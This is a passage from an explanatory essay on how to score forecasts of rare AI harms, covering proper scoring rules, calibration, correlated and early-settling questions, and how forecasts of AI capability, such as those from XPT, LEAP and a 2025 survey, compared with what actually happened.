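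A ranking also can't show how much a government should give up to reduce a risk. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Spending more on safety research could be worthwhile at either probability. Halting AI development might cause deaths by delaying medical advances, so it is much easier to defend at 1% than at 0.01%. No base rate can show which probability is closer to the truth.

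## Scoring forecasts of rare events

For harms short of extinction, people can wait for the outcomes and compare forecasts using a scoring rule, which is a simple formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. But when a harm is rare, so few cases occur that good and bad forecasters can get similar scores for a very long time.

### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

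Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a harm a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The 10% forecast scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, if the harm doesn't happen and ln 0.1, or −2.3, if it does.

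Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that a harm has probability *q* but reports *p*. The Brier score they expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Forecasters can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only if they report *p* = *q*. Their expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this expression is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when it is above, so the expected score is again highest at *p* = *q*.

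Some intuitive scores fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Someone who honestly gives a fair die a 17% chance of landing on six averages 0.72 under this rule, but could average 0.80 by claiming 5%. A forecaster who believed that a harm was 10% likely would expect 0.82 for saying so and 0.90 for saying 0%, so forecasters would do best to report 0% for every rare harm. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% is no better, because if one harm in a hundred happens, a person who rules them all out is right 99% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies of AI forecasters for reporting this measure.

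### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give 10% occur about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can be calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The first is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. The second is less well calibrated, since one in five of the favourites won rather than the one in ten they predicted, but their forecast is more useful.

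The average Brier score combines both qualities. If *b* is the share of questions that turn out yes, then

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events with that forecast happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and *b*.

| | 1% for every cardinal | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
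|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| *b*(1 − *b*) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster's score is 14% lower than the first's. This percentage is the second forecaster's skill relative to the base rate. It matters more than the raw score because, for rare events, forecasting the base rate alone produces a score that looks very good.

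*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the Brier Index as 100% × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100% and always saying 50% scores 50%. It reports that superforecasters score 70.6% on ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI models' forecasts with people's. But someone who gave every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope would score 90%, and so would someone who gave every cardinal 0%. A forecaster could therefore score 90% on a set of similarly rare harms without being able to tell which ones were more likely to happen.

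Kučinskas and colleagues say that the Index is as proper as the Brier score because it always ranks scores in the same order. A reader correctly questioned this in the comments. A forecaster facing 100 independent harms, each with a 1% chance, would expect an Index of 91.9% for honestly saying 1% and 92.3% for saying 0%. The Index is a reasonable way to display results, but organisers shouldn't pay people according to it.

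Mixing rare harms with ordinary questions also hides skill at forecasting the harms. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses 50% on the other questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but cuts the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10, which is better. Harm questions therefore need to be scored separately.

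Average scores are also hard to compare when people answer different questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. Metaculus addresses this with the peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. The comparison adjusts for difficulty, and the score stays proper because a forecaster can't affect the part that comes from other people's forecasts.

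Other ways of comparing forecasters can reward them for misstating their beliefs. Earthquake scientists have used a gambling score in which forecasters divide a pot according to the probability each gave to the outcome. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that this score is improper whenever three or more people play, because it rewards those who differ from the average. They also show that ranking forecasters by how well each does against one reference forecast can reward misstatement. If the true chance is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecaster does best by giving 0%.

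### 1% against 10%

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent harms a 1% chance, and another gives each 10%. When a harm doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 1.1 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. When a harm does happen, the evidence favours the second by 10 to 1. The ratios from separate harms multiply, so after *n* harms that don't happen, the evidence favours the first by 1.1^*n* to 1, which is 19 to 1 after 31 harms and 21 to 1 after 32.

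The logarithmic score measures the same thing. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster's total score is the logarithm of the joint probability they gave to all the outcomes, assuming the events were independent. The 21 to 1 ratio is therefore equivalent to a lead of 3.05 points in total score.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, give a reason to use such ratios as evidence. If the 10% forecaster is right, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 to 1 against them is at most one in 20, however often anybody checks. Common statistical tests don't have this guarantee. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulation, checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looked good produced a false winner up to 15% of the time, with tests meant to limit this to 5%. The guarantee is useful for forecasts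 of AI harm because people will check them constantly.

One harm can erase most of a lead built on non-events. If a harm occurs after 32 questions without one, the evidence for the first forecaster falls from 21 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and it takes about 24 more non-events to return to 21 to 1. Even if the 1% forecast is right, there is more than a one-in-four chance that at least one of the 32 harms will happen.

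A worse forecaster can easily lead early on. If each harm has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 53% chance that none of the first six will happen, and a forecaster who said 1% will then be ahead of one who said 10%. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* makes the same point about forecasting contests, where someone who is rightly less confident than the crowd will usually lose on a small set of questions. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average peer score, the winners had each answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now adds imaginary questions that score zero to bring short records up to 40. That may be enough for ordinary questions, but a record of 40 questions about harms with a 1% chance will contain no events about two times in three.

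If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of harm, another gives 10%, and neither is right, the choice of score can decide which one does better. Their average Brier scores are equal when the true rate is 5.5%, halfway between the forecasts. Their average logarithmic scores are equal at 4.0%, by a formula from Henzi and Ziegel. If harms happen 5% of the time, the 1% forecaster does better on the Brier score, because that forecast is off by four percentage points rather than five. The 10% forecaster does better on the logarithmic score, because that forecast is off by a factor of two rather than five.

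The evidence needed to test forecasts grows quickly as their probabilities shrink. Hadshar reports that in XPT, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median domain expert at 0.35%. In the table, these forecasts are handled the same way as the forecasts of 1% and 10%.

| Forecasts | One non-event favours the lower by | Non-events needed to reach 20 to 1 | One event favours the higher by |
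|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 32 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1.009 to 1 | 332 | 10 to 1 |
| 2.13% and 12% (XPT, by 2100) | 1.11 to 1 | 29 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.35% (XPT, by 2030) | 1.0034 to 1 | 880 | 35 to 1 |

If the world reaches the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe, the odds that superforecasters are right rather than experts will rise by a factor of only 1.0034. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would move from 50% to 50.09% in favour of the superforecasters, which is almost no evidence that the experts were wrong to worry. A decisive result would require observing 880 independent worlds, so forecasts like these need tests that don't depend on the outcome.

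Forecasts with probabilities this low are hard to test even in fields with thousands of outcomes. Serafini and colleagues compare forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000 for an earthquake in each of 10,000 small areas. They choose the higher forecast if more than 12 areas have an earthquake, the lower one if fewer than two do, and neither otherwise. If the higher forecast is exactly right, about ten areas should have an earthquake, and this method will choose that forecast only about a fifth of the time.

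### Harms that share a cause

The count of 32 assumes that the harms are independent, and AI harms probably aren't. A security flaw in one popular model could lead to fraud, a power cut and a data theft in the same month, and a strict new law could prevent all three. The Forecasting Research Institute has the same problem with XPT, because several of the questions that have settled are about AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. A forecaster who was right about the speed of progress would have been right on several of them.

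Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is *ρ*, then

effective number of questions = actual number ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the effective sample size of tests in which people try to make an AI model misbehave. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number.

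If all the harms depend on one shared cause, they form a single group. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which is about people rating AI answers, gives a formula for how many correlated observations are worth *n* independent ones: *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 − *nρ*). Applying it to the 32 harms gives these results:

| Correlation between any two harms | Harms needed to equal 32 independent ones |
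|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 47 |
| 0.02 | 88 |
| 0.03 | 776 |
| 0.04 | No number is enough |

The design effect gives only approximate figures, but a direct calculation gives a similar result. Suppose the 10% forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies lose control of their systems, in which case each harm has a 42% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 2% chance, so the average is still 10%. This forecaster would put the chance that none of the 32 harms happens at 42%, compared with 3% if the harms were independent. If none did happen, that would favour the 1% forecaster by only 1.7 to 1, instead of 21 to 1.

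Organisers can't make this correction from a list of separate probabilities, because two forecasters can give every harm a 10% chance and still disagree about whether the harms would happen together. Organisers would also have to ask about the shared cause, or about how many of the listed harms will happen.

When outcomes share a cause, forecasters can also gain by gambling. In the example, a forecaster who privately agreed with the 10% but reported 2% for everything, betting that companies would keep control, would finish ahead of an honest rival about 69% of the time and score very badly the rest of the time. A proper score penalises this on average, but a forecaster competing only for first place can still benefit from it. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each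 was correct. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the result.

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave lower weights to some questions whose outcomes were likely to be linked. Removing the weights left the same ten AI systems at the top, and only the systems in eighth and tenth place swapped positions. But the questions covered subjects from sport to petrol prices, which have much less in common than a list of AI harms would.

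### Questions that settle early

Most questions about AI harm have a deadline and can be settled before it only if the answer is yes. Scores based on the questions settled so far will therefore include too many yes answers.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a perfect forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 1,300 harms. Of these, 300 have a deadline at the end of 2027 and 1,000 have a deadline at the end of 2030. The harms that do happen are spread evenly over time. At the end of 2027 the record looks like this:

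| Deadline | Questions | Settled yes | Settled no | Still open | Yes as a share of settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 300 | 3 | 297 | 0 | 1% |
| End of 2030 | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 996 | 100% |
| Both | 1,300 | 7 | 297 | 996 | 2.3% |

The forecaster was exactly right, but among the settled questions, harms are more than twice as common as forecast. Judged only on the four settled questions from the later group, 10% would look like a better forecast than 1% by 10,000 to 1.

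The remedy is to score questions with the same deadline together, once that deadline has passed. The four early yes answers should therefore be scored at the end of 2030, together with about 990 no answers. Including them now causes the error, even though waiting leaves known answers unused until then.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in Metaculus data. Only 35 of 2,018 settled questions had a deadline still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That error is small for forecasts near 50%, but a similar shift among harms forecast at 1% would more than double their apparent frequency.

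Lehmann's other example is a set of forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008, giving the chance of large earthquakes in parts of California over 30 years. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck an area where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Nobody can judge the forecasts fairly until 2038, when the 30 years end and the areas without large earthquakes will count too. If the Survey had published a probability for each year, people could have scored the years up to 2019 straight away. Lehmann recommends collecting forecasts in this form. LEAP's question on when governments will restrict an AI release comes close to this, because members gave the years by which they thought a restriction 25%, 50% and 75% likely.

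The same mistake can make AI models look better at forecasting than they are. Researchers often test a model on past questions whose answers they already know. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could already know that it was no. They found that the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set, and at least 10% in another, could be deduced this way. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) avoids the problem with questions from forecasting sites by using only those whose original due date and actual settlement both fell within the same three and a half months.

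Scoring sites have to guard against forecasters who exploit when a question can settle. Metaculus averages scores over a question's life. A question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can settle early only as a yes, so a forecaster might say nearly 100% at first and lower the figure as 2030 approaches. To prevent this, Metaculus scores everyone zero for the days between an early settlement and the original deadline, and includes those days in the average.

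Judging forecasters only after a disaster is a related error, because it can favor those who exaggerate. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. The extremist's average squared error across all outcomes was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect to be judged this way have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody will check their false alarms.

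After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. After a major AI disaster, people who had always predicted one will probably be credited with foresight. It will be fairer to judge them by how many of all the disasters they considered highly probable actually happened.

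### A forecast of 0% that proves wrong

The two scores differ most when someone rules out a harm that then occurs.

| Forecast | Brier score if the harm happens | Logarithmic score if the harm happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Minus infinity |

When a rare event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0% chance gets a Brier score barely worse than one who gave it 1%. The logarithmic score gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, which the rest of the forecaster's record cannot offset.

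Over many questions, the Brier score can rank a flat 0% above a sensible warning. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event that happens one time in ten. The 0% forecast has an average score of 0.10 and the 25% forecast 0.1125, and lower is better. Serafini and colleagues show that, in general, 0% beats any forecast more than twice the true rate. This is because the expected penalty depends on (*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true rate, and any forecast above 2*q* is further from *q* than 0% is.

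Jewson thinks people should stop using the Brier score for this reason, and writes that a score based on likelihood, such as the logarithmic score, puts the 25% forecast ahead in every sample. That is true only if the event happened in the sample. There is a 35% chance that it won't happen in ten trials, and until it does, the 0% forecast leads on both scores, because no scoring rule can penalize a forecaster for ruling out a harm that hasn't yet occurred.

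The logarithmic score still seems the better choice for rare, severe harms. For someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster, the difference between 0% and 1% matters far more than the difference between 50% and 51%, and only the logarithmic score strongly reflects this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Serafini and colleagues suggest using it where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

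The logarithmic score's main drawback is its infinite penalty, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes has drawn criticism. If an event forecast at 0% happens, the forecaster's average score becomes infinitely bad, however good their other forecasts were. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. But the lower limit is too high for AI catastrophes, since XPT's superforecasters couldn't have entered their 0.01% for 2030. A limit of one in a million would cap the penalty at 13.8 points and still allow nearly every forecast anyone has seriously made. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead proposes a family of proper scores that stay finite and let the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates compared with overestimates. These scores are meant for judging estimates of how often a model will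 produce a given harmful output, at rates as low as one in a billion.

Mistakes in settling questions also hurt low forecasts most. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1–5% when AI tools look up the answers. Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance and the judge gets 1% of questions wrong in either direction. About 1.1% of these questions will then settle as yes, about nine in ten of them by mistake, and someone who says 1.1% will score better than someone who correctly says 0.1%. A list of rare harms will have few yes answers, so people can check each one by hand.

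## How forecasts of AI capability turned out

Few forecasts of AI harm have reached their deadlines, but many forecasts of AI capability have. The capability forecasts matter for harm because most harm forecasts depend on a guess about the pace of progress. LEAP's experts, for example, think an AI-caused global catastrophe is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow, so if they have misjudged the pace, their overall figure is probably wrong too.

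### The 2022 tournament

XPT participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, on subjects from bioweapons and nuclear arsenals to renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI results. Three are on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

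| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Favours the experts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, and if they were perfectly correlated, they would count as one result, favouring the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

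On the climate questions, unlike the AI ones, progress was slower than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

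Individual participants of both kinds were less accurate than two very crude rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of participants' forecasts did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

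For rare harms, the no-change rule means forecasting 0% every time. That looks good until a harm occurs, so the rule's success in XPT is little reason to expect no AI disasters. Scores on the AI tests rose quickly, so assuming no change there would have been a very poor forecast.

One objection is that the olympiad medal was a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the 2025 exam had one exceptionally hard problem, of a difficulty seen only twice before since 2000, and that AI could already solve problems like the others. On that view, the medal mostly showed better reliability. It is fair to warn against reading too much into a single date, since a less favorable mix of problems could have delayed the medal by a year. But the objection does little to defend the forecasts, because it means that AI had made most of the unexpected progress before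 the summer of 2025.

### Earlier records

Some other forecasters also underestimated AI progress, as XPT's participants had. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters from the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still forecasting too little progress.

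Forecasters have also overestimated some trends connected with AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament that offered prize money. Participants had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. The analysis was published with the caveat that nobody else had thoroughly vetted it. Later reviewers found a similar pattern, with test scores exceeding forecasts more consistently than AI's economic effects did.

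### Forecasts for the end of 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people about the coming year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped review the results. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. The respondents are a very poor sample of AI researchers, but their forecasts can still be scored against outcomes.

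| Test | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

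Two forecasts were almost exact, one was seven percentage points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%. The outcome was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error to nearly 13 points.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the median forecast before this announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. The 40% forecast therefore depends heavily on respondents who answered after the announcement.

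Respondents gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some expected the tasks to stay hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would look like evidence of a dangerous hacking tool. Those who relied on this argument about companies' incentives were wrong about the kind of ability that matters for harm.

They also forecast how OpenAI would rate the danger of its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Three questions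 are far too few to judge the forecasters, though.

The largest error was in the forecast of combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Threefold growth was at the optimistic end of what respondents assumed, and from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion it would have given $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

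People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall.

### LEAP's forecasts and the mathematics results

LEAP's members forecast further ahead, and AI has already passed many of the levels they predicted for the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of these forecasts with the results. Todd writes about AI progress and joined the panel in August 2025.

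| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
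| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was proved wrong soonest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it just after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved one each but three between them, so the jump was smaller than the best single score suggests. The forecast was still badly wrong, and Todd reports that the best score was 53% by the end of the year.

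The revenue figure combines two different measures. When customers buy AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). That difference could decide whether a close forecast succeeds, but it probably won't decide this one, because the total is already $10 billion above the forecast with five months left.

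Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster one continued. He also assumed test scores would rise in equal steps, when they tend to grow exponentially. If a score goes from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives a forecast of 20% after another year, while doubling every six months gives 40%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, which may be why respondents to the 2025 survey were roughly right about how fast SWE-bench Verified scores would rise but misjudged where they would level off.

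The biggest miss was in mathematics. In the ESPAI round of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Todd, who had given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, says the solution seems to be right but could take several years to validate formally. LEAP's experts did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues.

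Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was a narrower question, and the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. It requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish its proof. Publication can take years, so a forecaster who expected the September result could reasonably have given a much later date for this question.

Other ESPAI forecasts have also moved in one direction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task: 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If the forecasts were unbiased, revisions should move the date later about as often as earlier. Three revisions by different groups of respondents are weak evidence, but they fit the rest of the record.

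Forecasters seem to be learning. On a ten-point scale of AI's importance by 2040, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimate by 0.39 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and its experts raised theirs by 0.20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Raising every superforecaster's AI forecast because of XPT would correct some who have already stopped underestimating AI. Others still haven't corrected enough, since AI had almost reached the superforecasters' end-of-2026 figure before the survey closed.

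### Who chooses the forecasts to check

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, but four of the five settled predictions on the AI Forecast Ledger were overestimates. One was that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The other three were that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents and be smarter than any human. The fifth prediction, about an olympiad medal, came true. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which looked back in 2023 at 32 milestones from the first ESPAI round, judged the experts "just right".

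All three verdicts could be correct, because they concern different forecasts. The Ledger collects bold statements, several by the heads of AI companies. Todd considers those leaders a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. In much of his review, Todd checks his own forecasts. He is frank about his errors, but he chose which predictions to discuss, and someone else might have chosen topics on which forecasters had expected too much.

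The date of a review can skew it as well, because a tally of hits and misses made before the deadline will probably exaggerate how one-sided the errors were. A forecast that AI will score 32% by the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over, so a check in October will catch more underestimates than overestimates. The timing can't explain a score of 94%, and it doesn't affect the errors on questions that had already reached their deadlines, such as the ones about revenue in 2025.

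In January, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. If those figures were right, AI should manage about five of the ten. Cotra returned to the list in August, after a run of mathematical results seemed to have overturned one prediction. By then AI had beaten Pokémon games, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, probably made a passable simple game and arguably done publishable mathematics. Organising a wedding was still far off. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. Fixing the list in advance was a strength, but Cotra checked it early because of a surprise.

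Publishing the full list of questions in advance makes it harder to report only selected results. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) listed the 2025 survey's questions and promised to resolve all of them at the end of the year. The review therefore had to include the overestimate of public concern as well as the more striking underestimate of revenue. It also had to account for the question of whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for persuasion, which couldn't be resolved because the company had dropped the category.

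A list of forecasting questions reflects its writers' interests. About half of the survey concerned tests related to AI research, which its organisers expected to drive everything else. Without XPT's climate questions, the experts would have looked like better forecasters in general, when they were better only on AI. A list of questions about AI harm should include some that people worried about AI are likely to get wrong and some that unworried people are likely to get wrong.

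### From capability to harm

It is tempting to argue that people who underestimated progress must also be underestimating harm. LEAP's figures for a global catastrophe by 2100 (2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid and 5% overall) give a rough limit on how far the pace alone could take this argument. Ignoring the possibility of moderate progress, the overall estimate means putting a weight *w* on rapid progress such that

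2%(1 − *w*) + 10%*w* = 5%

which gives *w* = 37.5%. If those experts became certain that progress would be rapid, they should double their estimate to 10%. To go higher they would also have to decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had thought, and no test score can tell them that.

A new AI ability leads to mass harm only if someone deploys or steals the system, the safeguards fail, and people can't contain the damage. Forecasters can overestimate or underestimate the likelihood of each step. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that it advances faster than it is deployed. His example is driverless cars, which companies have to roll out city by city while satisfying one regulator after another.

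Most forecasters expected AI to have only small effects on GDP and employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right, even though they badly underestimated AI's capabilities. Forecast errors were smaller on questions closer to the wider economy. AI's FrontierMath score was about three times Todd's forecast, revenue in 2025 was about twice the median forecast, and the share of work done with AI's help was about 1.4 times what most people expected.

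AI's slow effect on the economy is some comfort about harms that grow with everyday use, such as fraud and mistakes in medical advice. It is much less reassuring about catastrophes, because one capable system in the wrong hands could do enormous damage before AI had any visible effect on GDP. Slow economic change may also only postpone harm. The forecasters were right about the economy up to 2026, but nobody can yet say whether they will be right about 2035.

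Cotra thinks AI progress could accelerate dramatically but doesn't believe that early milestones should automatically raise the probability of extreme outcomes. One reason is that Cotra chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at such tasks. Causing a catastrophe, like planning a wedding, involves many steps that nobody has specified and other people who respond along the way.

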